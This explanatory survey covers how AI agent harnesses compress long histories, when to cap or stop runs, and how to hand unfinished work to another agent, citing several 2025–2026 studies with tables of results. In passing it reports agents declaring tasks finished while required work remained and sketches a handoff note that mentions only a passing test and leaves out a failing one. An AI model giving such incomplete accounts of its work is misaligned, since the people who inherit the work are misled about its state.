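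At D = 0.5, a history of 20,000 tokens shrinks to 10,000. A smaller cut keeps more information, but the history soon triggers compression again.

Widely used coding agents make quite different choices.

| Agent | When it compresses | What it does | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | After 80 events by default | Summarises the older half | The first few events and the latest half |
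| Gemini CLI | At half of the context window | Shortens tool outputs, summarises the older 70% | The latest 30% |
| Claude Code | Near the limit (97% of a one-million-token window) | Clears tool outputs, summarises everything | Nothing |

### One run, compressed in two ways

Suppose an agent is fixing a program that puts some invoices in the wrong tax year. Its first eight steps go like this:

1. It runs the tests. One called "tax_year" fails.
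2. It searches for the function that sets the tax year and finds four files that use it.
3. It opens the settings file. One of the 300 lines gives 6 April as the start of the tax year.
4. It comments that the time zone may be wrong, and edits the file dates.py.
5. It reruns the tests. The first test now passes, but two others fail.
6. It comments that the edit broke the export feature, and undoes it.
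7. It opens export.py.
8. It opens invoice.py, where the mistake is.

The history is now long enough to trigger compression. A harness that keeps only the latest three tool outputs removes those from steps 1 to 5. A harness that writes a full summary might replace all eight steps with this: "The tax_year test fails. Changing the time zone in dates.py did not work. Next, correct invoice.py."

| Fact | After clearing | After the full summary |
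|---|---|---|
| The tax_year test fails | Lost | Kept |
| The exact edit that failed | Kept in the tool call | Lost |
| That edit broke the export feature | Kept in the agent's comment | Lost |
| Which two tests it broke | Lost | Lost |
| The tax year starts on 6 April | Lost | Lost |
| The text of invoice.py | Kept | Lost |

After clearing, the agent can edit invoice.py immediately, whereas after the summary it has to reopen the file and has no reminder to protect the export feature. A better summary would have mentioned the exports and the date, but the summarising model would have had to identify them as important.

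Some lost facts are easier to recover than others. The agent can find the start of the tax year in one step by reopening the settings file, but it would have to repeat the bad edit to find out which two tests broke.

### Clearing preserved more successes than summarising

Satish and colleagues tested 65 compression policies, each combining a method, a trigger and, in most cases, a depth. They ran three fairly small open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 40 from Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line jobs such as data processing and system administration. Each model attempted each task three times under each policy it was tested with, except that the researchers tried some triggers and depths on only a subset of the tasks.

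The compression triggers were set low so that compression could be studied in ordinary runs, most of which would never fill the context window. The main trigger for Qwen3.5 on SWE-bench was 15,000 tokens, although the model could handle about 102,000. The results therefore show what an agent loses when the harness compresses early, but provide little evidence about runs that would otherwise have to end.

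The table gives the share of attempts on the 100 SWE-bench tasks that succeeded.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Devstral | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 53.0% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| Truncation | 44.3% | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| Clearing at the trigger | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% |
| Clearing after every step | 51.3% | 38.7% | 41.3% |
| Full summary | 42.0% | 52.7% | 28.3% |
| Clearing, then a full summary | 52.0% | 54.3% | 36.3% |

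With Qwen3.5, clearing at the trigger used 57% as many tokens as running without compression and left the success rate almost unchanged. Full summaries used 59% as many tokens but lowered the success rate by 11.0 percentage points. Since token use was nearly the same, the difference in success must come from what each method removed.

Giving the full summary a fixed structure didn't help much. The structured version had sections for the task, the files changed, the files read, the exact commands and errors, and the current state. It did about as well as free prose with Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, and 5.4 points worse with Devstral. Keeping the latest steps word for word alongside the structured summary raised success by 6.7 to 8.7 points on all three models, and clearing old outputs before writing the summary raised it by 7.7 to 9.7 points.

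Other effects depended on the model. Clearing after every step hardly affected GLM-4.7 but lowered Devstral's score by 17 points, and the study doesn't establish why. An operator who changes models should therefore retest the compression policy.

The set of tasks an agent solves can also change while the average stays the same. If a task counts as solved when at least two of three attempts succeed, Qwen3.5 solved 53 tasks without compression and 52 with clearing followed by a full summary. Those 52 included seven tasks it hadn't solved without compression, and eight of the original 53 were no longer solved. Some of this difference is probably chance, since the uncompressed agent would not have solved exactly the same tasks twice either.

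Compression did more harm on Terminal-Bench. With Qwen3.5, 11 of the 12 policies compared on all 40 tasks lowered success by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that agents on SWE-bench can recover lost information from the code itself, while command-line jobs depend more on earlier outputs and actions. This explanation is plausible and matches the difference between the settings file and the two broken tests in the invoice example.

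The token threshold that triggers compression may matter just as much, however. For Qwen3.5 on Terminal-Bench it was 3,000 tokens, perhaps four or five pages, so one long command output could trigger compression. With truncation, the harness compressed about nine times per solved run on Terminal-Bench and fewer than two on SWE-bench. The benchmarks therefore differ in how often the agent lost information as well as in how easily it could recover it.

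Tests with different triggers support this explanation. On 25 SWE-bench tasks, raising Qwen3.5's trigger from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens cut the average number of compressions from 4.85 to 1.15 per run at D = 0.5. The success rate rose with every method tested, and with full summaries it rose from 50.7% to 62.7%.

Increasing the cut depth D from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced success from 61.3% to 50.7% with truncation but raised it from 50.7% to 60.0% with full summaries. Deeper truncation deletes more of the history. A shorter summary also loses detail, but it delays the next summary, so the agent spends less of the run working from a summary of a summary.

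### Fewer tokens, but sometimes a longer or dearer run

Compression makes the next request more expensive because it changes text the provider has cached. Satish and colleagues estimate input costs by pricing cached tokens at a tenth of the normal rate and everything a summarising model reads at the full rate.

Suppose a harness clears a history of 20,000 tokens down to 12,000 and leaves only the first 2,000 unchanged. If a token costs one unit at full price and a tenth of that when unchanged, the next request costs 200 units for the unchanged part and 10,000 for the rest. Without clearing, the same history would have cost 2,000 units, so clearing adds 8,200. Each later step then saves 800 units, because the history is 8,000 tokens shorter. Clearing starts to save money overall on the eleventh later step.

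If a model instead reads 18,000 tokens to write a summary that leaves the history the same size, the extra cost is 26,200 units, which takes 33 later steps to recover. Cutting more of the history recovers the cost sooner, because it leaves less text to charge at full price and saves more on every later step.

These costs help explain the study's estimates for Qwen3.5 on SWE-bench, which come from a formula rather than real bills. Clearing at the trigger cut the estimated input bill by 29%, but clearing after every step cut it by only 5%, because the harness kept changing recent text.

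Compression didn't always save time either. On SWE-bench, clearing at the trigger cut Qwen3.5's running time by 21%, while full summaries left it unchanged. On Terminal-Bench, every policy made runs longer, most by 5% to 80%, even though most used only a quarter to two fifths of the tokens. Writing summaries took 28% to 46% of the time in successful runs that used them.

Having a smaller model write the summaries did not recover that time, and it lowered success. Qwen3.5's success rate with full summaries fell from 53.3% when it wrote them itself to 37.3% with one smaller model and 28.0% with another. The choice of summariser mattered much less when old outputs were cleared first.

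### When the context window is actually full

The Texas comparison is somewhat unfair to compression because the uncompressed agent usually had plenty of room in its context window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. Without compression, a run ended in an error when its history outgrew the limit.

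Compression improved success most with the smallest windows, and less as the window grew. Most of the benefit came from preventing the errors that occur when the history outgrows the window, which let agents get as far as editing and testing the code. Compression otherwise changed the agents' behaviour little, though their runs became longer. This fits the Texas results. Even a lossy summary is useful if the agent would otherwise crash, but the agent has little to gain from losing part of a history that still fits.

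The most efficient policy in this study had two stages. When the history passed a lower threshold, the harness cleared bulky old outputs. It wrote a summary only if the history still passed a higher threshold. The policy succeeded about as often as the other compression methods and needed fewer summaries.

Fan and colleagues also gave agents a tool for recalling cleared outputs. The agents rarely used it, and it didn't improve their success. An agent may have no indication that a cleared output contains something it needs. In the invoice example, the placeholder for the settings file wouldn't show that the file mentions 6 April.

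More capable models seem to tolerate frequent compression better. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on six sets of long tasks while limiting the history to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. The change in success ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.6. The table shows SWE-bench Verified results for these two models and two open-weight models.

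| Limit on the history | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3 Coder Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added limit | 70.0% | 84.4% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| 48,000 tokens | 73.6% | 88.8% | 69.4% | 49.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 72.0% | 85.0% | 68.2% | 40.4% |
| 16,000 tokens | 68.8% | 84.6% | 65.0% | 3.6% |

Qwen 3 Coder Next's score fell sharply at the tightest limit because the model wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compressions. The other Qwen model lost only 3.6 points, so not all open-weight models are badly affected.

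The content of the summaries may also have helped. Belcak and colleagues found that the best ones were briefs for the remaining work rather than accounts of what had happened. Each brief contained the original task nearly word for word, the agent's current activity and next steps, a plan, the conditions for completing the task, and any facts or file locations needed to continue. Such a summary for the invoice agent would probably have listed "the export tests still pass" as a condition for finishing.

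Belcak and colleagues estimate 2.2- to 8.8-fold savings, but they assume providers would charge much less for shorter contexts. At current list prices, the results are mixed. With the 16,000-token limit on SWE-bench Verified, the total cost fell from $420 to $313 for Opus 4.5 but rose from $168 to $203 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Bringing old details back when they matter

Newer methods try to avoid permanent losses by keeping the full history outside the model's view and choosing parts of it for each step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, describe one that works as follows:

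1. The harness saves every tool call and output, and divides the outputs into small pieces, such as individual records.
2. The agent maintains a note of roughly 128 words on what it has completed, what remains and what to do next.
3. Before each step, a small trained model ranks the old pieces by their relevance to the task and the latest output.
4. The harness shows the agent the note, the latest step and as many of the top-ranked pieces as fit in about 16,000 characters.
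5. It adds any other piece that the small model considers at least 50% likely to be useful in the next action.

Unlike the recall tool that Fan and colleagues tested, CarryOn brings evidence back without the agent having to ask for it. In 40.2% of runs, it dropped a piece of evidence and later restored it. In one run, an agent saw a payment card's details at step 21. CarryOn removed them from the agent's view at step 26 and restored them at step 29, when the agent used them to add the card and refill a balance.

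In another test, an agent had to approve all of this month's payment requests from the user's roommates. Nine of 47 requests qualified. An agent using an older summarising method approved only seven, because the summary left out two of the identification numbers. With CarryOn, the agent still had the full list and approved all nine.

Across three benchmarks and three models, agents using CarryOn completed 75.7% of tasks on average, compared with 62.4% for agents that kept the full history and 69.0% for the best competing method. They also made 10.1% fewer tool calls than agents with the full history. Many compression methods make runs longer, so this reduction counts in favour of selecting evidence instead of summarising it.

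But CarryOn didn't always reduce the number of model calls. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, it cut Qwen3.8's calls from 1,531 to 935 without changing the success rate. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks across several apps, it raised the model's success rate from 65.5% to 84.5% but increased its calls from 1,361 to 3,255. The extra calls may have been worthwhile, but a tight cap would have cut some of those runs short.

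Much of the benefit may also come from the agent's short note rather than the trained selection. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld, removing the note lowered success from 79.8% to 66.1%. Replacing the trained selection with the most recent pieces lowered it only to 76.2%, a difference of six tasks in a single set of runs. None of the three benchmarks involves fixing software, and the small model needs separate training for each one, so it is too early to say whether CarryOn would beat simple clearing in a coding agent.

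### Why a compressed run still needs a cap

Compression can prevent a run from ending at one limit, but the run may then reach another. In the Texas study, Satish and colleagues stopped SWE-bench runs after 25 minutes or a set number of steps. GLM-4.7 often reached the time limit when it used full summaries, and Devstral often reached the step limit when the harness cleared an output after every step. Time limits also accounted for a substantial share of failures on Terminal-Bench for all three models.

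Losing information can directly cause extra steps. Suppose the harness keeps only the latest four outputs, and the agent tries to read five files before editing any. When it opens the fifth, the harness clears the first. The agent reopens the first, and the harness clears the second. Each reopened file adds only a short tool call and a placeholder to the history, so the agent could repeat this many times before filling the context window. Fan and colleagues' harness warns an agent that repeats the same call several times in a row, but it would miss this loop because each call opens a different file than the last.

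The Texas runs didn't necessarily fail in this way, but some needed many more steps. On Terminal-Bench, combining truncation with clearing after every step increased model calls by about 180% with Qwen3.5 and 152% with Devstral. Those figures cover only a few tasks, which the agent solved both with and without compression.

A summary could also prolong a hopeless run by hiding signs of failure. An agent that can see 12 failed attempts has much more reason to give up than one that reads "tried several fixes; next, adjust the parser". Satish and colleagues say compression can cause extra steps and model calls, and the earlier work they cite for this includes *The Complexity Trap* (2025), by Lindenbauer and colleagues at JetBrains Research. That paper argues that simply hiding old tool outputs is as efficient as summarising them.

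The Texas results don't settle whether hidden failures are the cause. The run-length comparison covers only successful runs, and hidden signs of failure would matter most in unsuccessful ones. GLM-4.7's timeouts fit the explanation, but they could equally come from the time it takes to write summaries. The summary prompts also included a specific instruction to report the errors encountered, so summaries written from a less careful prompt might hide more.

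Compression can make a few runs very long even when typical runs stay about the same length. With GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified, the 16,000-token limit raised the median total history from 18,000 tokens to 26,000 and the longest from 173,000 to 605,000. In one run, the harness compressed the history 61 times.

All of these studies score an unfinished run by whether it solved the task, so they can't show whether stopping with a partial result would have been better. An experiment with an expense-report agent tests this directly. A cap on tool calls has to cover the whole run, because a harness like Belcak and colleagues' starts a new conversation after each compression, and a separate count for each conversation would restart from zero every time.

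## An expense-report agent: compression against stopping early

When a business traveller claims a hotel bill, someone usually has to split the total into parts such as the room, taxes and breakfasts. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (June 2026), Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues at Microsoft gave this job to an agent and varied how much of its history the model could see. None of their configurations was designed to test a cap, but they recorded how much of each bill the agent left undone, which gives a fair idea of what a person would have had to finish.

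### Fifty hotel bills, five times each

The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's accounting software. For each bill, it had to create a line for every item, choose one of 23 categories for it, enter the amount, and continue until the unallocated balance was exactly zero. The bills had between 4 and 23 lines, with a median of 8. One bill of $333.05 had five items, including two hotel taxes of $6.82 and $10.23. If the agent mistook the second tax for a duplicate and skipped it, $10.23 would remain unallocated and the company couldn't finalise the report.

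Every reply from the software repeats the state of the form, at 500 to 3,000 tokens a time, so most of a long history describes forms that have since changed. Lodha and colleagues compared three ways of handling it:

- Full history keeps everything.
- Pruning keeps the latest five tool calls and their results, which cover about two lines of a bill.
- Pruning with summaries also has a model write a short note on the calls that the harness removes.

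In all three configurations, a second model played the user and answered the agent's questions. The agent attempted the same 50 bills five times in each, for 250 runs per configuration.

| History | Fully itemised | Average share of the bill itemised | Tokens | Hours for 50 bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 71.0% | 92.0% | 1,481,000 | 14.6 |
| Pruned | 79.0% | 96.9% | 535,000 | 5.4 |
| Pruned, with summaries | 91.6% | 99.6% | 553,000 | 5.8 |

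Summaries added only 3.4% to the tokens and 7.4% to the time. The true token increase may be higher, because the paper describes its totals as the tokens of the agent and the simulated user, and doesn't mention the model that writes the summaries. The paper presents the token counts as totals for 50 bills, but they are more likely averages per bill, because about 2,500 output tokens across 50 bills would be only 50 per bill, too few to fill in eight lines. The ratios are the same either way. Compared with keeping the full history, pruning probably saves a smaller share of money than of tokens, since it disrupts caching.

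The benefit of pruning alone is uncertain, because its success rate varied across the five rounds with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, about as much as its lead over full history. Adding summaries reduced the deviation to 1.7 points and raised the lead to 20.6, much too large to be chance. The three configurations ranked in the same order on travel receipts, on meals and gifts, and on the hotel bills with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's success rate rose from 88.0% with full history to 94.5% with pruning and summaries. It used 37% fewer tokens with the shorter history but took 11.3 hours instead of 6.2.

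### Outdated forms and forgotten balances

Lodha and colleagues sorted every unfinished run by its cause.

| Cause of failure | Full | Pruned | Pruned, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on an outdated form | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Stopped too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Duplicated or skipped a repeated item | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Wrong category | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Error in using the form | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Amounts didn't add up | 4 | 4 | 1 |
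| All unfinished runs | 73 | 53 | 21 |

In one run with full history, an early snapshot of the form showed a room charge of $180 and $420 still to allocate. The agent added a tax, made several more calls, then worked from the early snapshot and entered the room charge again, so the report it submitted was $180 over. Pruning removes such snapshots, and failures of this kind fell from 34 to six.

But pruning also removes the balance. In another run, the agent saw that $240 remained and added a $45 parking charge. The harness then dropped the message with the balance. The agent could have checked the current balance with one more call, but it submitted the report with $195 missing. Early stops doubled from nine to 18, though the paper says they tripled.

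With summaries, only three runs stopped early. The published sample summary records that the agent opened a report for $612.40 and added a room charge of $180.00 and a tax of $14.40. It doesn't give the remaining amount, but an agent reading it can see that most of the bill is missing.

It is less clear why such a short summary helps so much. Each summary covers about three calls before the latest five, yet keeping the latest *ten* calls in full, without summaries, raised success only to 80.0%. Perhaps the older summaries stay in the history and build up into a list of every line entered. The paper calls the method a "running summary", but its algorithm doesn't specify whether older summaries are kept. Or a few words may be easier for the model to use than raw form data.

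A harness could also prevent many early stops without using a summary, by checking the balance before it lets the agent submit. This kind of check would be useful for much more than hotel bills. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that pursue patients' cases for them, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the action limit.

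### What an accounts clerk would inherit

The published rates and failure counts together give the state of all 250 runs in each configuration.

| State of the bill at the end | Full | Pruned | Pruned, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 177 | 197 | 229 |
| Unfinished, at most a tenth left | 8 | 20 or 21 | 20 |
| Unfinished, more than a tenth left | 65 | 32 or 33 | 1 |
| Average left on an unfinished bill | 27% | 15% | 4% |

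The paper reports that pruning left "six tasks (13%)" with more than a tenth of the work unfinished. Six of 50 is 12%, and 13% is an average of 6.5 bills per round. The paper also reports that with summaries, one task in 50 was left in this state, but its figure of 0.4% is one run in 250.

On the $333.05 bill, the averages in the last row come to $91, $48 and $14. With full history, a clerk would get back 29 of every 100 bills, most of them with a large part missing, compared with about eight with summaries, nearly all of them close to done. A nearly finished bill may still be slow to fix. If three nights of a stay are missing, the clerk can see where to continue, but finding the source of a $14 discrepancy might require comparing every line with the receipt.

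The measure counts an overspent bill as having less than a tenth left, so the averages understate the work a little. But only eight unfinished runs with full history are in that row, so at least 26 of the 34 failures from outdated forms must have left a large amount unallocated, unlike the run with the duplicated room charge. The measure of completeness also depends only on the balance, so a bill with the right amounts in the wrong categories would apparently pass, and the clerk can't skip the 229 complete ones.

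The study's nearest equivalent to stopping early is a fourth configuration, which had full history but no simulated user. GPT-5 often paused to ask a question, and the run ended there because nobody answered. The agent completed 8.0% of the bills and itemised 59% of the average bill. It used 533,000 tokens, about as many as the pruned agent that itemised 97%, so stopping partway with a full history saved no tokens compared with continuing to the end with a short one. However, these runs ended because of an unanswered question, not a cap on tool calls, and a person could have answered it.

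### When to compress and when to stop

Misleading text in the history held back the 34 runs that worked from outdated forms, and compression removes that text. A cap would only have stopped those runs with fewer lines entered.

Compression also helps when an agent's history no longer fits in its context window. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) compared small models with and without compression in short context windows. Without compression, the agent abandoned a task when its window ran out, much as an agent with a tool-call cap would on reaching the cap. With compression, the agent kept working on those tasks, so it used 14% more model time. It used the same number of tokens overall, and each solved task cost 13% less.

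The case for a cap is strongest when the agent keeps acting and the result no longer improves, and compression can bring this about. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, gave seven models questions about business data, with and without a working memory that the model rewrote after every step. GPT-5.5 answered one question in five to seven calls with its full history. With the rewritten memory it had recorded the same answer by call nine, then spent about 300 more actions "verifying" it. On one benchmark, 42% of its compressed runs reached 100 model calls, at eight times the cost, and none of its uncompressed runs did. (The rewrites count as calls, so 100 calls is about 50 steps.)

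Better summaries probably wouldn't have prevented this, because 81% of the repeated actions by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 re-checked a value that was still in memory. A cap of 30 steps would have ended the run above after the agent had already recorded the answer.

Most compressed runs don't go so badly wrong. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that coding runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 steps with summaries, 50 with full history and 44 when the harness just hid old tool outputs. They suspect the summaries hid signs of failure.

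Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed recorded coding runs and scored the patch after every command with tests that the agent never saw. For one model and harness, stopping each run at the ideal moment would have saved 75% of the cost. Just over half of that saving would have come from stopping successful runs as soon as the patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded.

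An agent can't know the ideal moment to stop, but it can estimate when a successful run is done. In a repeat test on new runs, stopping once the agent's own tests had passed twice on the same patch saved 22.8% and lowered success by 1.0 point, though the data can't rule out a loss of more than two points. Hopeless runs are harder to recognise because they give no such signal. *EET* (2026) describes a method that uses experience from earlier runs to end coding runs early. With GPT-5-mini, the method cut three agents' costs by 19% to 55%, and none of them solved fewer tasks.

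Risk is the other reason to stop. For the expense agent, the dangerous call is submitting the report, so pausing for approval before it would protect the company better than a low cap on tool calls.

An operator can use both methods. The expense agent could run with pruning and summaries while the harness reads the balance after each new line. If the balance hasn't moved in ten calls, the harness stops the run and hands over the lines entered so far. A hard cap remains as a backstop, and it should depend on the length of the bill. At two or three calls a line, a 23-line bill needs up to 69 calls, so a flat cap of 50 could stop a run that was going well. A cap of ten calls plus four per line would allow 42 calls for the median bill and 102 for the longest.

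### A test that counts the clerk's time

No published experiment appears to compare compression with capping the agent and having a person finish the task, at the same total cost including the person's time. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) comes fairly close, since it transfers a run once from a cheap model to a strong one within a budget, but no person takes part.

A cost estimate that leaves out people's time can easily miss most of the cost. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. Researchers also need to measure how long repairs take, because the results depend on it. *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, found that experts needed 109 minutes on average to review a model's draft, and assumed that they would redo a failed one from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recalculates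 GDPval's results with other assumptions. Doing the tasks by hand took 404 minutes. Using GPT-5 first made the work 1.12 times faster if failed drafts needed a full redo, but up to 3.56 times faster if every draft needed only review.

The expense task would suit a fair test, because the accounting software shows the balance and the receipt settles the rest. It needs four arms:

1. Clerks itemise the bills alone.
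2. An agent with full history stops at a cap and reports what it has done, and a clerk finishes the bill.
3. An agent with pruning and summaries runs until it finishes or reaches a very high limit, and a clerk checks and completes the bill.
4. The same compressed agent also stops when the balance stalls.

Each arm gets the same budget and a random selection of bills from one pool, and works until the money runs out. An accountant who doesn't know which arm processed each bill then checks the results. The outcome is the number of bills the accountant finds correct in every line and category.

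The total cost must cover all model use at billed prices, including summaries and handoff reports, and every minute a clerk spends reading, checking and correcting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) also counts the costs of the delay to the task and the interruption separately from the time a person takes to answer, and the test should do the same. To make the comparison fair, the cap in the second arm should be set using uncapped runs on other bills. Those runs can't replace the compressed arms, because compression changes what the model sees.

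Some invented prices show what would decide the result. Say a clerk costs 50 cents a minute and needs two minutes to check any bill and four more to finish a half-done one. A run capped halfway costs 30 cents, so the bill costs $3.30. A compressed run that finishes costs 60 cents and leaves about 12 seconds of repairs, for a total of $1.70. But a compressed run that gets stuck halfway and uses $6 before its distant limit brings the total to $9.00. If *p* is the share of runs that get stuck, compression is cheaper when

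1.70(1 − p) + 9.00p < 3.30,

which means when fewer than 22% of runs get stuck. If the fourth arm stops the stuck runs after 60 cents, they cost $3.60 each, and the average at 22% is only $2.12.

If the third arm produced a higher number of correct bills than the second, that would favour compression. The cap would do better if many runs got stuck, or if the clerks took longer to find wrong categories in bills that looked complete than to enter missing lines. If the clerks working alone did best, neither kind of handoff would be worthwhile.

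The test should record how many minutes each bill takes, because the bills the agent hands back may be the slow ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) shows that if an agent leaves 20% of cases to people, and those cases take twice the average time, people still do 40% of the original work.

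## Interrupted coding tasks: what the next worker needs

Whoever takes over half-finished software has no equivalent of the receipt a clerk can check an expense report against, so they must work out what the agent changed, why, and what it had already tried. KC and Budathoki (2026) call this extra effort "handoff debt". In *Handoff Debt*, they measured it by interrupting coding agents and giving the unfinished work to other agents.

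### Stopping a run partway through a fix

The study used 75 issues from SWE-bench Verified, all from the difficulty tiers between 15 minutes and four hours. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, worked on each one. The researchers froze the repository, the project's folder of code, at up to three moments in each run:

- after the first edit to the source code (75 cases)
- after the first test or build result that followed an edit (75 cases)
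- after the first edit that followed a failed test (31 cases)

In 61 of these 181 cases, the code already passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Another 110 still needed work, and in the remaining 10 the agent had broken something that worked before.

A second agent then took over each case four times, with a different handoff each time:

- Repository only: the original task and the files as they stood.
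- Raw trace: the same, plus the log of the first agent's commands, outputs and edits.
- Summary notes: the task and files, plus a prose account of the log written by the first agent's model.
- Structured notes: the task and files, plus a record with fixed fields.

The successors were Qwen itself and two other open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2. Each could take up to 500 steps. Their prompt included instructions to check the earlier agent's account against the repository and preserve any fix that already worked.

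### What each handoff saved

The table gives the share of the 181 cases that were solved and the median effort per takeover. An event is one action by the model or one tool output, so one tool call is roughly two events.

| Successor | Handoff | Solved | Events | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
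| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3,940,000 |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1,660,000 |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2,300,000 |
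| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2,300,000 |

Qwen needed about 50 tool calls to finish when it had only the files, but about 20 when it had the raw trace. KC and Budathoki attribute the difference to repeated exploration, such as rereading files and rerunning tests, though they don't count repeats directly. A successor with notes could also save calls by skipping checks it should make, but that should have lowered its success rate, which never fell overall. The savings are smaller when the researchers compare runs pair by pair, at 42% to 50% of events for Qwen with the raw trace and only 1% to 18% for Gemma with structured notes.

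The models ran on local servers, so the study counts tokens, not dollars. Its totals leave out the tokens used to write the notes, but this hardly matters. The median raw-trace prompt had 87,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 tokens, and the notes saved between 420,000 and 1.6 million tokens.

Agents that inherited Qwen's edits without an explanation seem to have done about as much work as agents that started from the issue. On the same 75 issues, the three models had medians of 107, 49 and 167 events when they started from the issue, and 99, 49 and 175 when they inherited only the repository. The comparison is rough because some issues supplied more interruptions than others.

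The effect on success was less consistent. The raw trace helped all three successors, but the gains from notes were clear only for Devstral. It broke 14 of the 61 fixes that were already correct when it had only the files, compared with four when it had structured notes. That difference accounts for 10 of its 19 additional successes.

Completing unfinished work remained hard with any handoff. Qwen had the best result on the 110 cases that needed more work, solving 31 with summary notes, compared with 26 from the files alone. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of notes than without them.

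The notes helped most after the agent had seen a test fail and responded to it. In those 31 cases, Devstral solved six with the files and 11 with structured notes. Immediately after a first edit, structured notes made no difference to Qwen's success rate, and Gemma solved one fewer case with them. A run that reaches a cap will usually have had more failures than any of these, so notes may help more there than these averages suggest.

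No format was best on every issue. The successor solved one issue only when given the raw trace, and another only when given the structured notes, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the fix. On a third issue, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed with them but succeeded with either the raw trace or the summary.

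### The fields of a structured handoff

The structured notes have 14 fields. The harness fills half of them from its logs and the files, and the model writes the others.

To see what they hold, take the earlier example of an agent fixing a program that puts some invoices in the wrong tax year. It had tried a change to dates.py, which broke the export feature, and undone it. Suppose it now corrects invoice.py and reruns all the tests. The tax-year test passes, an export test fails, and the agent reaches its cap. A good handoff would look like this:

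| Field | Filled by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| State of the repository | Harness | Changed since the start |
| Changed source files | Harness | invoice.py |
| Other files left behind | Harness | check_dates.py, a scratch script |
| Latest test command | Harness | pytest tests/ |
| Outcome since the latest edit | Harness | Failed: 41 passed, 1 failed |
| Test evidence | Harness | export_csv expected "2025–26" but got "2025" |
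| Current state | Harness | Unresolved; needs completion |
| Problem understanding | Model | Invoices dated 1 January to 5 April belong to the tax year that began the previous April. |
| Completed work | Model | invoice.py now uses the 6 April start date from the settings file. |
| Evidence observed | Model | The tax_year test failed before this edit and passes now. |
| Failures observed | Model | Changing the time zone in dates.py broke exports, so I undid it. |
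| Remaining uncertainty | Model | I haven't checked whether other reports also read the year from invoice.py. |
| Rollback notes | Model | Reverting invoice.py restores exports but brings back the original bug. |
| Recommended next action | Model | Open export.py, correct how it formats the year, and rerun all tests. |

The harness can list the changed files by comparing the repository with its starting version, so the list includes edits that the model fails to report. The list should also include scratch files, such as check_dates.py, since the next worker could mistake them for part of the fix. Recording the exact test command lets the next worker reproduce the failure in one call. The test result needs its own field because it applies to the current code only if the test ran after the latest edit.

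The "current state" field is the weakest of the harness's entries because, in a real project, the harness can base it only on tests it can run. KC and Budathoki sort their results using similar labels based on the hidden tests, but they write that the notes contain nothing from those tests.

The model has to supply the reasons. A list of changed files shows that invoice.py is different but not what the agent thought was wrong with it, and the next worker can spot a mistaken diagnosis only if the agent wrote it down. The agent undid its failed change to dates.py, so the files contain no trace of it, and without the note the next worker could easily try it again. The uncertainty and the recommended action also point the next worker to code the agent never opened.

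These entries are only as reliable as the model's account of its own work, which is a reason to have the harness fill in every field it can.

Suppose the handoff listed only completed work: "Corrected the tax-year calculation in invoice.py. The tax_year test now passes." Both sentences are true, but a colleague who read them would reasonably accept the change and break the exports. If she ran all the tests first, she would find the failure but wouldn't know whether the agent had caused it. She might spend an hour investigating the time zone.

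### Six models take over the same history

*Handoff Debt* varied the handoff and used three fairly small successor models. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, October 2026) holds the earlier history and the handoff point constant and compares six receiving models, including larger commercial ones. Its benchmark uses 300 recorded coding runs and 739 synthetic tasks.

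In the synthetic tasks, GPT-5 starts the work and another model, the receiver, continues it. The tasks cover project briefs, customer orders and progress reports on code. A receiver passes only if it meets all of the 8 to 17 criteria for its type of task, such as keeping a choice the user confirmed earlier or not repeating an address change. Li and colleagues gave each receiver either the end of the transcript or a structured record of the same length, written by GPT-4.1. They also tested the full history.

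| Receiver | End of transcript | Structured record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
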